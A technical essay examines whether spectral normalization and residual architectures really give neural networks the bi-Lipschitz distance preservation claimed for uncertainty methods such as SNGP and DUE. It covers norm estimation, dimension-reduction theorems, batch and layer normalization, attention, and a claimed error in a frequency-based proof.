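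A safe cap requires only an estimate of the spectral norm that is never too low, which Gram iteration provides. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is at least as large as the spectral norm. It then replaces W with WᵀW, which squares every singular value and makes the largest one more dominant, and takes the square root of the new Frobenius norm. Later rounds repeat the replacement and take the fourth root, then the eighth, and so on. For diag(3, 1), the estimates are 3.162, 3.009 and 3.0001. Using the first estimate to cap the norm at 0.9 gives a true norm of 0.85, whereas power iteration gave 1.21. The drawback is that each round multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector.

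Gouk and colleagues compute two norms directly from the weights, the largest sum of absolute values in any column of W and the largest in any row. The square root of their product is another upper bound on the spectral norm. For the kernel (1, 1, 1), both sums are 3 and the bound is exact. For (1, 1, −1), the bound is still 3, but the true norm is at most about 2.24, so a cap based on the bound would be stricter than necessary.

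### Why the product of layer norms is too high

Even multiplying exact layer norms usually overstates α. The product is the true constant only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose a branch applies diag(0.9, 0.3) and then diag(0.3, 0.9). The product of the norms is 0.81, but the branch multiplies both coordinates by 0.27. The block's guaranteed lower constant is therefore 0.19, although the block actually preserves at least 0.73 of every distance.

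Activation functions add to the gap between the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give the example of y = ReLU(1000x) followed by z = ReLU(−1000y). The product bound is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always 0 and the true constant is 0.

The same function can also have many different product bounds. Since ReLU(2x) = 2·ReLU(x), doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes the layer norms but not the output. Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large product bound. They cite earlier measurements in which the product exceeded tighter estimates by factors of 100 to more than 10²⁰. Those networks had unconstrained weights, so the figures don't apply directly to networks with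 capped layers.

Overestimating α is safe for the lower bound, because the branch is certainly contractive if the product of the true layer norms is below 1. The slack in this estimate may compensate for layers that exceed their cap, and some branches remain contractive when c is above 1, but we can't identify which ones by running power iteration on individual layers.

The constraint also excludes some acceptable branches. Multiplying the branch with a true Lipschitz constant of 0.27 by 3 would leave it contractive, but the product of its layer norms would be 2.43. *Invertible ResNets for Inverse Imaging Problems* reduces this problem by using soft shrinkage as its activation, which moves every number towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. Its slope is 1 except in a small interval around zero, whereas ReLU has slope 0 for all negative inputs.

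### Tighter upper bounds for whole branches

Considering several layers together gives a tighter bound. For example, the function ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) has a true Lipschitz constant of 1. Its first layer has norm √13 and its second √2, so multiplying the norms gives a bound of about 5.1. But the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1, so the slope of the whole function is 3a − 2b for some a and b in that range, which lowers the bound to 3. Semidefinite programming, a form of optimization over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, applies the same idea to whole networks.

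On a three-layer network trained on MNIST, Kuang and colleagues obtained a product bound of 26.78. A semidefinite method lowered it to 17.88 in nearly five minutes. Rescaling the neurons to minimize the product gave 21.94 in 31 seconds, more than half of the improvement in about a tenth of the time. All three are upper bounds, so the true Lipschitz constant may be lower.

Such calculations are slow to repeat during training. An alternative is to construct the weights so that the bound always holds. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) does this for residual blocks whose branches have several layers, while an earlier construction, SLL (SDP-based Lipschitz layers), allowed only one inner layer. The paper expresses the Lipschitz condition for the whole block as the requirement that a large matrix has no negative eigenvalues. It then factors this matrix as LDLᵀ,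 where L is triangular with ones on its diagonal and D is block-diagonal. The requirement holds if none of D's blocks has a negative eigenvalue.

A 2×2 example shows why this is easier to enforce. For the matrix with rows (2, b) and (b, 2), the entries of D are 2 and 2 − b²/2. Both are positive exactly when b lies between −2 and 2. If we set b = 2·tanh(t), where t is any real number, the matrix is always valid. Similarly, Juston and colleagues choose the weights layer by layer so that every block of D stays positive. The bound then holds throughout training without relying on an estimate to converge.

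They report accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL on 121 tabular datasets. These experiments test classification and robustness to small input changes, not detection of unfamiliar inputs.

A tighter bound does not necessarily lead to a better network. Kuang and colleagues trained with the simple product bound but replaced the usual activation with the pair (cos x, sin x). The derivative of this pair always has length 1, so no neuron stops responding to changes in its input. For most of the Lipschitz limits they tested, their classifiers reached a lower loss than SLL and three other constructions. Because the activation differed as well as the bound, it may account for much of this advantage.

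All of these constructions give only an upper bound. To get a lower bound as well, one would apply Juston and colleagues' method to the branch alone, with a limit below 1, and then add the skip connection. Their formulas allow this because they include a matrix that multiplies the skipped input, and setting that matrix to zero leaves only the branch.

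## Network components that break the guarantee

The proof of the lower bound covers a stack of blocks that each add a contractive branch to an unchanged input. Researchers often extend its conclusion to whole networks. For example, Willette, Lee and colleagues (2021) write in *Meta Learning Low Rank Covariance Factors for Energy-Based Deterministic Uncertainty* that bi-Lipschitz regularization enforces an upper and a lower bound on each function that operates in feature space. Wide ResNet-28-10, the residual network that DUE and SNGP use for CIFAR-10, contains several functions for which this is false.

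A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The network's first convolution turns the three colour channels into 16. Twelve residual blocks follow, in three groups of four. The groups output 160, 320 and 640 channels respectively, and the second and third each halve the height and width. Batch normalization, a ReLU and an average over the remaining 8 × 8 positions then produce the 640 features.

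### From 3,072 numbers to 640 features

The drop in dimension already rules out a lower bound. Theorem 1 of Smith and colleagues states that no map from n numbers to fewer than n numbers is bi-Lipschitz. For this network, the proof by contradiction runs as follows:

1. Suppose f is bi-Lipschitz. The upper bound makes it continuous. The lower bound makes it one-to-one.
2. Append 2,432 zeros to the 640 features. The result is a continuous one-to-one map from 3,072-dimensional space into itself.
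3. By Brouwer's invariance of domain theorem, the set of outputs of such a map is open. Every output therefore has a small ball around it that consists entirely of outputs.
4. But every output ends in 2,432 zeros. Changing one of these zeros by any amount, however small, gives a point that is not an output, so no such ball exists.

Smith and colleagues say that papers on uncertainty had overlooked the theorem, though they don't present it as new mathematics. The proof works for any open region of the input space, so restricting the inputs to valid pixel values doesn't avoid the problem.

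If a network has fewer features than input dimensions, inputs with identical features can be far apart. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from the surface of a sphere in n dimensions to fewer than n numbers gives some pair of opposite points the same output. For instance, if temperature and air pressure vary continuously over the Earth's surface, there are always two opposite places with the same temperature and pressure. Likewise, every sphere in the network's input space contains two opposite points with identical features. On a sphere of radius 10 around a training photograph, these points are 20 apart. The lower constant m is therefore zero, however the network is trained.

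Some of these spheres extend beyond valid pixel values, but a similar argument works inside the valid range. If pixel values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the negative of an image x is 1 − x. A generalized form of the theorem applies to the images in which at most 640 of the 3,072 pixel values lie strictly between 0 and 1. At least one of these images must have the same features as its negative, even though the two differ by 1 in at least 2,432 pixel values. They are therefore at least √2432 ≈ 49 apart, out of a possible √3072 ≈ 55, though they need not look like photographs.

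Smith and colleagues also sketch a way to construct such pairs. Near any input, the network is almost linear, and its matrix of derivatives has 640 rows and 3,072 columns. There are therefore at least 2,432 independent directions in which a step of length ε changes the features by only about ε². Many small steps in such directions can cover a long distance while barely changing the features.

The map from (x₁, x₂) to x₁² + x₂² shows how distant inputs can have nearly equal features. Starting at (1, 0), each step of 0.01 at right angles to the radius raises the feature by 0.0001. A little over 300 such steps lead to the opposite side of the circle, about 2 away from the start, and raise the feature by a total of about 0.03. With steps of 0.001, the total rise is about 0.003.

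Smith and colleagues require that no two steps have a negative inner product, so that the steps don't cancel out. This condition is too weak, because 100 steps of length 0.01 at right angles to one another end only 0.1 from the start. They acknowledge that the construction is less precise than their proof, and the theorem doesn't depend on the construction.

### Distances that can survive

An uncertainty estimate needs only the distance from a new input to the training data, not the distances between all pairs of inputs, and a network can preserve that distance with very few features. For example, the single feature f(x) = ‖x − x₀‖ is the exact distance to a training example x₀. All points on a sphere around x₀ have the same feature value, which differs from the value at x₀. Likewise, the two opposite points in the Borsuk–Ulam argument have the same features as each other, but not necessarily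 the same features as any training photograph.

A large reduction in dimension can also preserve the distances within a finite set of images. Liu and colleagues mention this possibility and cite Avrim Blum's work on random projection. Suppose we multiply 10,000 test images by a random matrix with 640 rows, whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/640. With probability above 99%, all 50 million distances between the images change by less than 20%. The matrix still erases 2,432 of the 3,072 input dimensions, so anyone who can choose the inputs freely can find different inputs that it maps to the same output.

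The theorem also assumes that the inputs fill a region of the full 3,072-dimensional space. If photographs formed a smooth, bounded surface with at most 320 dimensions, 640 features would be enough for a bi-Lipschitz map of that surface. OOD inputs such as random noise could still lie outside the surface.

Spectral normalization does not enforce any of these weaker properties, although a frequency analysis by Smith and colleagues suggests that the coarse content of images may survive.

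Liu and colleagues base SNGP on a proposition that assumes inputs and features have the same dimension, and they acknowledge that strict distance preservation is "both impossible and likely undesirable" in practice. It is impossible because networks reduce the dimension. They consider it likely undesirable because a very strict cap pushes every block towards the identity, which limits what the network can learn. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that DUE's downsampling operations are not bi-Lipschitz. They also say that its uncertainty estimates are not guaranteed to be correct.

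### Layers that change the size of the representation

The table shows how the network's components, and one that older ResNets use, affect the two bounds. "Lost" means the component maps some different inputs to the same output whatever its weights are. "Not guaranteed" means whether the bound holds depends on the weights, and spectral normalization doesn't rule out weights that break it.

| Component | Lower bound | Upper bound | Repair |
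|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | Not guaranteed | Holds | Add channels of zeros instead |
| Strided convolution | Lost | Holds | Move pixels into channels |
| Average over all positions | Lost | Holds | None that keeps 640 features |
| Shortcut with a projection | Lost if strided, otherwise not guaranteed | Holds with a larger constant | Zero padding or semi-orthogonal weights, if not strided |
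| ReLU after the addition | Lost | Holds | Leaky ReLU, or ReLU inside the branch |
| Batch normalization in the branch | Not guaranteed | Finite but uncapped | Cap its scale, or move it between blocks |
| Coefficient of 1 or more | Not guaranteed | Holds with a larger constant | Coefficient below 1 |

Smith and colleagues explain that a strided convolution is an ordinary convolution followed by decimation, which keeps only every second pixel in each direction. Decimation turns both (1, 5, 1, 5) and (1, 9, 1, 9) into (1, 1). Decimation therefore has no lower bound, but it never increases a distance, so the upper bound still holds. Pooling has the same effect. Averaging turns both (1, 5) and (3, 3) into 3, and the average at the end of the network stays the same however we rearrange the 8 × 8 positions.

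Strided convolutions don't have to collapse different photographs together. The first group of blocks expands the 3,072 input numbers to 163,840. The second group reduces them to 81,920 and the third to 40,960, which is still more than the input had, so all photographs can remain distinct. The patterns that a strided convolution discards may be ones that no photograph produces. The dimension count makes collapse unavoidable only at the final average, which reduces 40,960 numbers to 640.

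A network can halve the resolution without any loss by moving each 2 × 2 patch of pixels into four channels. If it keeps every number, it ends with at least 3,072 features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues decided against reversible networks, which avoid lossy downsampling, because they use considerably more memory and can be difficult to train. Smith and colleagues use BlurPool, which blurs the image before dropping pixels. Blurring changes which differences disappear, but it loses just as many dimensions.

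The first block of each group has a different problem. Its output has a different size from its input x, so it can't add x unchanged. A 1 × 1 convolution P on the shortcut converts x to the right size, and the block computes Px + g(x). If s is the smallest singular value of P, the proof gives a lower constant of s − α instead of 1 − α, and an upper constant of ‖P‖ + α. With P = diag(0.9, 0.1), for example, a branch with α = 0.1 can erase the second coordinate. Spectral normalization limits the largest singular value of P but not the smallest. In the second and third groups, P also skips three out of every four pixels, so s is zero.

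In the first group, only the number of channels changes, from 16 to 160. Channels of zeros could be added without changing any distance. Luo and colleagues show that a semi-orthogonal matrix P with at least as many rows as columns, so that PᵀP = I, also preserves all distances. With fewer rows than columns, it still has an upper constant of 1 but erases some directions. Smith and colleagues use zero padding for the additional channels and BlurPool wherever the resolution drops. Zero padding can also replace the network's first convolution, which has no shortcut and therefore no lower bound beyond its own smallest singular value.

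The original ResNet design applies a ReLU after each addition, so a block computes ReLU(x + g(x)). The block can then map different inputs to the same output even if the branch is constant and α is zero. With g(x) = −2, for instance, it maps both 0.5 and 1.5 to 0. The Wide ResNet puts its ReLUs inside the branches, except for the one after the last block. A leaky ReLU would keep a lower bound because it multiplies negative numbers by a small factor, such as 0.1, instead of replacing them with zero. But with a factor of 0.1, using one after each of 12 additions would shrink the network's guaranteed lower constant by a factor of 10¹².

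### Batch normalization

Batch normalization subtracts each channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by a learned weight γ and adds a learned offset. At test time the mean and variance are fixed, so the layer multiplies each channel by γ/√Var and shifts it by a constant. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore max|γ/√Var|, taken over the channels. For example, if one channel has γ = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the constant is at least 10.

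SNGP applies spectral normalization only to the convolutions, so these factors have no upper limit. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured them in 15 Wide ResNets trained without spectral normalization. The factors reached about 12, and 95% of them exceeded 1.

Each branch of the network has two convolutions and two batch normalization layers. Without batch normalization, capping the Lipschitz constant of each convolution at 0.95 would limit α to 0.95² ≈ 0.90. If both normalization layers have a constant of 12, the bound on α rises to 0.95² × 12² ≈ 130. Such products usually overstate α, so its true value is probably much smaller. But normalization constants of only 1.06 are enough to raise the bound above 1, which breaks the guarantee.

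Batch normalization can also cancel the cap on a convolution. In each branch, the first convolution feeds directly into a normalization layer. Suppose the convolution multiplies a channel with standard deviation 1 by 5. With γ = 1, the normalization layer then divides by 5, so the two layers together multiply by 1. If spectral normalization reduces the convolution's factor to 0.95, the normalization layer divides by 0.95, and the two layers still multiply by 1. The cap on the first convolution therefore has almost no effect on the function that the branch computes. Because the normalization layers divide by smaller standard deviations, their factors may also be larger in networks with spectral normalization than in the 15 networks that van Amersfoort and colleagues measured.

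DUE extends spectral normalization to batch normalization layers by scaling down γ whenever the layer's Lipschitz constant exceeds the cap. This gives the whole network a known upper bound. A lower bound would require the product of the constants in a residual branch to stay below 1. Smith and colleagues tried to keep batch normalization's constant below 1 and found such networks difficult to train, because the cap greatly changes how the layer behaves.

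Batch normalization can't make a residual branch expansive if it is placed between the blocks instead of inside the branches. It also has a positive lower Lipschitz constant as long as no γ is zero, but it can still distort distances by scaling channels differently. If it scales one channel by 12 and another by 0.5, the layer alone has a distortion of 12/0.5 = 24.

### Coefficients above 1

The proof requires α to be below 1, so in a branch with two convolutions and no batch normalization, the coefficient c must also be below 1. But according to Smith and colleagues, most work on uncertainty uses coefficients between 3 and 6. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose 3 for DUE because it was the lowest value that did not significantly reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues treat c as a setting to tune on validation data.

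With c = 3, the two convolutions allow α to reach 9, and with c = 6 they allow 36. The lower bound 1 − α is then −8 or −35, which gives no information because distances are never negative. If the two batch normalization layers are also capped at 3, the limit on α is 3⁴ = 81.

A branch can destroy information without such large values. If the first convolution passes its input on unchanged and the second multiplies it by −1, with a ReLU between them, then for any input without negative numbers the branch outputs −x and the block outputs 0. Both convolutions have a spectral norm of 1, a third of what c = 3 allows. Every coefficient of 1 or more permits this branch, so the proof gives no better lower bound for c = 3 than for a network without spectral normalization.

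The upper bound still holds, but it is very loose. If we ignore batch normalization and projections, 12 blocks with α = 9 can stretch a distance by a factor of up to 10¹². With α = 36, the limit is about 7 × 10¹⁸.

Even with a large coefficient, some trained branches may still turn out to be contractive.

### Attention and layer normalization

Liu and colleagues also apply their argument to transformers and test SNGP on the language model BERT. A transformer represents a text or an image as a sequence of vectors, called tokens. Its blocks contain two kinds of residual branch. One is a small fully connected network, whose Lipschitz constant can be capped by spectral normalization in the usual way. The other is an attention layer, which combines information across tokens.

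Standard dot-product attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. It multiplies the tokens by learned matrices, takes dot products between the results, and applies softmax to turn these products into positive weights that add up to 1. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this layer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

They give a short proof for tokens that are single numbers x₁, …, x_N. The weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to exp(a·xᵢ·xⱼ), where a comes from the learned matrices. If xᵢ = 0, all the weights are equal and the output is the mean of the tokens. A small change in xᵢ shifts the weights, and the output changes at the rate

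a·Var(x₁, …, x_N) + 1/N.

The variance is unbounded, so the rate is too. For the tokens 0, s and −s with a = 1, the rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100.

Capping the learned matrices reduces the factor a but doesn't limit the variance. Spectral normalization therefore doesn't give an attention branch an upper bound, and the proof of the lower bound fails without one. The problem is that the inputs to the softmax are products of tokens, which grow faster than the tokens themselves. The softmax function itself is not the cause, since Luo and colleagues prove that its Lipschitz constant is 1/2, correcting an earlier value of 1.

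Limiting the size of the tokens restores an upper bound. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) cites a finite bound for tokens inside a ball of radius r and argues that the restriction hardly matters in practice because the set of possible inputs is finite. Contraction, however, depends on the size of the bound. In the example with three tokens, multiplying the permitted range by 10 makes the rate about 100 times larger, so a contractive branch would have to divide its output by a factor about 100 times larger.

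Kim and colleagues propose an attention layer whose Lipschitz constant has an upper bound over all inputs. It bases the attention weights on the squared distance between tokens instead of their dot product, and it uses the same learned matrix for both tokens. The bound grows with the number of tokens N, roughly as √N·log N. For 128 tokens and 12 attention heads of width 64, with all weight matrices at a spectral norm of 1, their formula gives about 60. Dividing the layer's output by slightly more than this makes the branch contractive, which restores both bounds for the block, but it also makes the branch very weak if the formula overestimates the true constant.

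Transformers use layer normalization where convolutional networks use batch normalization. It works on one token at a time, subtracting the mean of the token's coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation. This can map distant tokens to the same point, since (1, −1) and (100, −100) both become (1, −1). It can also move nearby tokens far apart when their standard deviations are small. The points (0.001, −0.001) and (−0.001, 0.001) become (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are 1,000 times as far apart. Implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid division by zero. With a typical value of 10⁻⁵, layer normalization can still stretch distances by a factor of up to 316, before multiplying by its learned weights.

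The effect depends on where the normalization layer is. BERT normalizes after each addition, which removes almost all information about a token's overall size and leaves no useful lower bound. The only fix is to replace the layer, because its purpose is to remove this information. Most vision transformers normalize inside the branch, so the shortcut still carries the original token. Normalizing there also solves the problem of unbounded attention, since the normalized tokens all lie within a ball. But the factor of 316 can push α far above 1, so the lower bound is still not guaranteed. Raising the added constant to 1 and capping the learned weights at 1 would keep the layer from stretching any distance, but would also weaken the normalization.

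### A header with only an upper bound

In *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header*, Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues (2026) leave a pre-trained vision transformer unconstrained and replace its output layer with a header of two linear layers and a ReLU. Every weight in the header follows a Gaussian distribution with a learned mean and spread. The header makes 50 predictions with randomly drawn weights, and the uncertainty is the standard deviation of these predictions. Spectral normalization divides the means and spreads by the same estimated norm, so that each layer has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.

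Schäfer and colleagues call their model bi-Lipschitz-constrained, but they state that they strictly enforce only an upper bound, and only on the header. For the lower bound, they assume that pre-training has kept the transformer from collapsing its inputs. Even the upper bound seems approximate, because a Gaussian weight can take any value. Dividing its mean and spread by a fixed number makes very large draws rarer but doesn't exclude them.

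They use the model to find mislabelled training images, and report finding more than 93% of them when 15% of the labels are wrong. This result doesn't test the assumption about the lower bound, because the method combines the header's uncertainty with distances between features from a separate network, a ResNet-50, and because a mislabelled image is usually a familiar image with the wrong label.

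Pre-training can't provide a lower bound for all inputs. The transformer reduces 150,528 numbers to 384 features, so every sphere in its input space contains two opposite points with identical features. Pre-training may well keep different photographs apart, though.

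## What downsampling networks may still preserve

A network that turns 3,072 numbers into 640 features cannot be bi-Lipschitz, yet some of these networks still detect unfamiliar images well. One explanation, from Smith and colleagues, is that a spectrally normalized network may lose fine detail when it downsamples but keeps differences in the coarse content of images. Another is that real data fill only a small part of the input space, and that a network can preserve distances within that part.

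### Which differences survive decimation

Decimation keeps every second pixel. For example, on a ring of eight pixels, any pattern is a sum of waves, from 0 cycles around the ring (uniform brightness) to 4 cycles (alternating light and dark pixels). Decimation leaves four pixels, on which a wave can complete at most 2 cycles, the Nyquist limit.

Faster waves turn into slower ones, an effect known as aliasing. Cosine waves with 1 and 3 cycles both have the values 1, 0, −1 and 0 at the four remaining pixels. The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1, …) becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), which looks like uniform brightness.

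A low-pass filter before decimation removes the waves above the limit, so the alternating pattern becomes zero instead of false brightness. BlurPool approximates this filter. Filtering also makes the loss predictable, because two images become identical only if they differ solely above the limit. Differences below the limit are well preserved. On the ring, decimation divides the length of every such difference by √2, which adds no distortion.

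The Wide ResNet halves the resolution twice, so its last feature map can represent only frequencies up to a quarter of the highest frequency in the input. The residual blocks must therefore preserve differences in this low band.

### The frequency theorem

Convolutions and batch normalization can't move content from one frequency to another. A convolution multiplies each frequency component by its own factor. At test time, batch normalization multiplies all the components in a channel by the same factor and adds a constant, which changes only the channel's average value.

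ReLU mixes frequencies. For example, it turns (1, −1, 1, −1) into (1, 0, 1, 0), which is a uniform brightness of 0.5 plus a weaker alternating pattern. A branch could use this new low-frequency content to cancel the low-frequency content that the shortcut carries.

Smith and colleagues look for a condition that prevents this. ReLU multiplies an image by a mask that is 1 where a pixel is positive and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying two signals pixel by pixel convolves their spectra, which spreads each frequency's content over other frequencies. The condition is that the low band *dominates* the spectrum, meaning it holds at least as much mass as any other band of the same width.

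By their Lemma 1, convolving a spectrum with any normalized, non-negative spectrum cannot increase the mass in its dominant band. Suppose three bands hold 6, 3 and 1, and the convolution averages each value with its left neighbour, wrapping around at the end. The new values are 3.5, 4.5 and 2, so the first band falls from 6 to 3.5. No such convolution could raise it above 6, because each new value is a weighted average of the old ones.

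Lemma 2 applies this to a pair of images. If low frequencies dominate the difference x − y, then ReLU reduces the distance between the low-pass filtered versions of x and y. Theorem 2 extends the result to a residual block B(x) = x + g(x). With H for the low-pass filter, the proof gives

‖H(B(x)) − H(B(y))‖ ≥ (1 − α)‖H(x) − H(y)‖.

This is the usual lower bound, with filtered distances in place of full ones. It requires that:

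1. the branch consists of convolutions, ReLUs and batch normalization, and is contractive layer by layer;
2. low frequencies dominate the difference between the two signals at the input to every ReLU;
3. the shortcut leaves low frequencies unchanged;
4. a low-pass filter precedes every decimation.

For a whole network, the second condition has to hold for the feature maps at every layer. Two photographs that differ mainly in coarse content may have feature maps that differ mainly in fine detail, and the theorem does not cover that case. Smith and colleagues did not prove that dominance carries over from one layer to the next, and they concluded from their experiments that no such proof exists without further constraints on the architecture.

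Strided convolutions inside a branch pose another difficulty, because the theorem treats decimation as a separate step after the block. In his doctoral thesis, *Structure and Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Smith (2022) shows that one can always move the decimation to the end of the branch. For example, dropping every second pixel and then adding neighbours gives the same result as adding pixels two apart and then dropping every second sum.

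Even when all the conditions hold, the constant may be tiny. Twelve blocks with α = 0.9 guarantee only 10⁻¹² of the low-frequency distance, the same fraction as for the full distance. The guarantee also covers only the last 8 × 8 feature map, not the 640 features, because the final average keeps only the uniform brightness of each channel. Narrowing the low band to uniform brightness could extend the guarantee to those features, but uniform brightness would then have to dominate every difference.

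### An error in the proof

The appendix proves Lemma 2 by moving along the straight line between images x and y. At each point on the line, ReLU applies a mask to the difference v = x − y, so the change in ReLU's output is an average of masked versions of v. The proof replaces this average with the worst mask on the line and uses the convolution M ∗ V, where M and V are the spectra of that mask and v.

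These spectra are complex-valued, but Lemma 1 needs non-negative masses, so Smith and colleagues take magnitudes and set |M ∗ V| equal to |M| ∗ |V|. But complex numbers with opposite phases cancel when added, so |M ∗ V| can be smaller than |M| ∗ |V|. If the cancellation happens at high frequencies, the low band's share of the spectrum can rise, contrary to the proof's conclusion.

Two images on a three-pixel ring, x = (3, 3, −1) and an all-zero image, provide a counterexample to Lemma 2 when the low band contains only uniform brightness. The spectrum of x has magnitude 5 for uniform brightness and 4 for each of the two other frequencies, so the low band dominates. ReLU gives (3, 3, 0), with magnitudes 6, 3 and 3, so the low band grows from 5 to 6. The proof convolves magnitudes, which would give 6, 5.67 and 5.67, so the growth in the low band's share would not appear.

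Now let the branch multiply the ReLU output by −5/6. The branch is contractive, with α = 5/6, and meets every other condition. The block's output is (0.5, 0.5, −1), whose mean is zero, like that of the all-zero image. The low-frequency distance drops from 2.89 to 0, although the theorem guarantees that at least a sixth of it remains. Theorem 2 is therefore false as stated. The thesis reworks the proof for two-dimensional images but keeps the same step.

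A weaker bound does hold, and it needs no analysis of ReLU. Filtering never lengthens a vector, so the low-frequency part of the branch's difference is at most α‖x − y‖. The reverse triangle inequality then gives

‖H(B(x)) − H(B(y))‖ ≥ ‖H(x) − H(y)‖ − α‖x − y‖.

If filtering leaves a fraction ρ of the length of x − y, the right side of the bound is (ρ − α)‖x − y‖, which is positive when ρ exceeds α. In the counterexample, ρ is 0.66 and α is 0.83. With α = 0.5, the same pair would have kept a positive low-frequency distance. The bound also has to hold at every block, since ρ can change from one block to the next.

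### What trained networks do

A false theorem may still describe trained networks well. Smith and colleagues tested both its condition and its conclusion on Wide ResNets. They trained a small network on MNIST and FashionMNIST, with 25 random seeds per dataset, and a large network on CIFAR-10, with 5 seeds.

On FashionMNIST, low frequencies dominated 86% of the inputs but only about 18% to 54% of the feature maps, depending on the layer and coefficient. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 66% for the inputs and 17% to 95% for the feature maps. So the condition fails too often to explain much. But the failures may be mild, because a plot in Smith's thesis shows that differences between CIFAR-10 feature maps have most of their power at low frequencies.

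The tests supported the conclusion much better. For successive positions in the small network, the table gives the share of tests in which the branch contracted the low-frequency distance.

| Coefficient | FashionMNIST, positions 1 to 4 | MNIST, position 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.98, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.95, 0.92, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.55 |
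| 9 | 1.00, 0.85, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.61 |
| No normalization | 1.00, 0.86, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.60 |

The perfect scores in the first row may be automatic. Smith and colleagues set out to filter the branch outputs and then compare them, but their formula for the test filters the inputs before applying the branch. Any contractive branch passes that version by definition, regardless of how it affects different frequencies. If their code follows the formula, the first row shows only that spectral normalization made the branches contractive.

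The last row shows that networks without any normalization still passed nearly all the FashionMNIST tests and every CIFAR-10 test. Ordinary training seems to produce branches that contract the differences between familiar images. The experiment therefore doesn't show that spectral normalization is the cause, at least at the coefficients of 3 and above that most people use. Coefficients below 1 did clearly make a difference at the first position on MNIST, but the results there for 3, 6 and 9 are close to those without normalization and vary a lot between seeds.

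Networks with large coefficients often failed the test early in training but passed it later. Smith and colleagues have no explanation for this. In his thesis, Smith concludes that the Lipschitz constant may matter less in practice than in the proof, and that some other feature of the architecture may be responsible. He also suggests lowering the coefficient only towards the end of training, in case a tight limit mainly hampers the early stages.

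All the pairs in these tests came from a single dataset. An uncertainty estimate depends on the distance between a familiar image and an unfamiliar one, and the tests did not measure that distance.

### A search for collapsed pairs

Smith and colleagues also looked for collapse directly. The construction they sketched alongside the dimension theorem is too slow for this, because it requires a singular value decomposition at every step. Their practical algorithm keeps a single number constant instead, the distance between the current features and the original ones:

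1. Store the features y₀ = f(x₀) of the starting image, and perturb the image slightly. Without the perturbation, the distance to y₀ would be zero and would have no usable gradient.
2. Draw a random direction v.
3. Compute the gradient of ‖f(x) − y₀‖ with respect to the image.
4. Subtract from v its component along this gradient.
5. Take a small step in the remaining direction, and repeat from step 2.

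For example, with gradient (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the subtraction leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to the gradient. The feature distance is constant along this direction only to first order, so the distance slowly grows as errors add up over many steps. Drawing v only from low or only from high frequencies restricts the search to coarse or fine changes, respectively.

On CIFAR-10, the search moved images by about 4.47 in every setting. The features moved by 0.89 with a coefficient of 0.9 and by 0.67 without normalization. This suggests that normalization makes collapse somewhat harder to find, but these are raw distances, and a network with larger features overall would also show larger movement.

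With a coefficient of 0.9, low-frequency changes moved the features less than high-frequency changes did (0.63 against 0.90). One would expect the opposite if the network preserved low-frequency differences in particular. Smith and colleagues take this as evidence that the search finds low-frequency image changes that become high-frequency changes in the feature maps. Such image pairs violate the layer-by-layer condition, so they don't contradict the theorem.

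The algorithm may also miss more distant pairs, because random directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly perpendicular and many random steps cover little distance. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models (2023)* describes a related search, Level Set Traversal, that keeps the classifier's confidence, rather than the feature distance, roughly constant. It also removes the component along a gradient, but adds a small step that raises the confidence again, which counteracts the accumulating error.

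To test whether the missing condition was the cause, Smith and colleagues inserted a low-pass filter after every residual block. A search restricted to low frequencies then no longer found changes that left the features nearly unchanged, but unrestricted and high-frequency searches still did. By the weaker bound, such filters help because an ideal filter passes only low frequencies to the next block, so ρ is 1 there and a contractive branch preserves at least 1 − α of the distance.

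The filters made classification much less accurate. With the theorem's cutoff, a 32 × 32 feature map can carry no more detail than an 8 × 8 one, so the early layers cannot use fine texture to recognize objects. Smith and colleagues left open whether a milder constraint would work.

Even a network that preserved every low-frequency distance would be less sensitive to some OOD inputs. White noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so a low-pass filter that keeps a quarter of the frequency range in each direction leaves one sixteenth of the noise's energy and a quarter of its norm. The same filter can remove a fine texture entirely.

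### Data on a low-dimensional surface

The second explanation, which doesn't depend on frequencies, is that photographs fill very little of the space of possible pixel values and may lie near a smooth surface, or manifold, with far fewer than 3,072 dimensions. *A GPU-Oriented Algorithm Design for Secant-Based Dimensionality Reduction (2018)* uses Whitney's embedding theorem to show that 2d + 1 features are enough to represent any compact d-dimensional manifold without collapse.

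Whitney's theorem doesn't limit the distortion, but results on random projections do. *Random projections of random manifolds (2016)* credits Baraniuk and Wakin, among others, with showing that a random linear map preserves the geometry of a smooth manifold, with an accuracy that depends on the manifold's curvature and volume. Low distortion on the data is thus possible without any training. Iwen, Schmidt and Tavakoli (2021), in *Lower Bounds on the Low-Distortion Embedding Dimension of Submanifolds of $\mathbb{R}^n$*, prove that even the best nonlinear map could not achieve this with many fewer dimensions.

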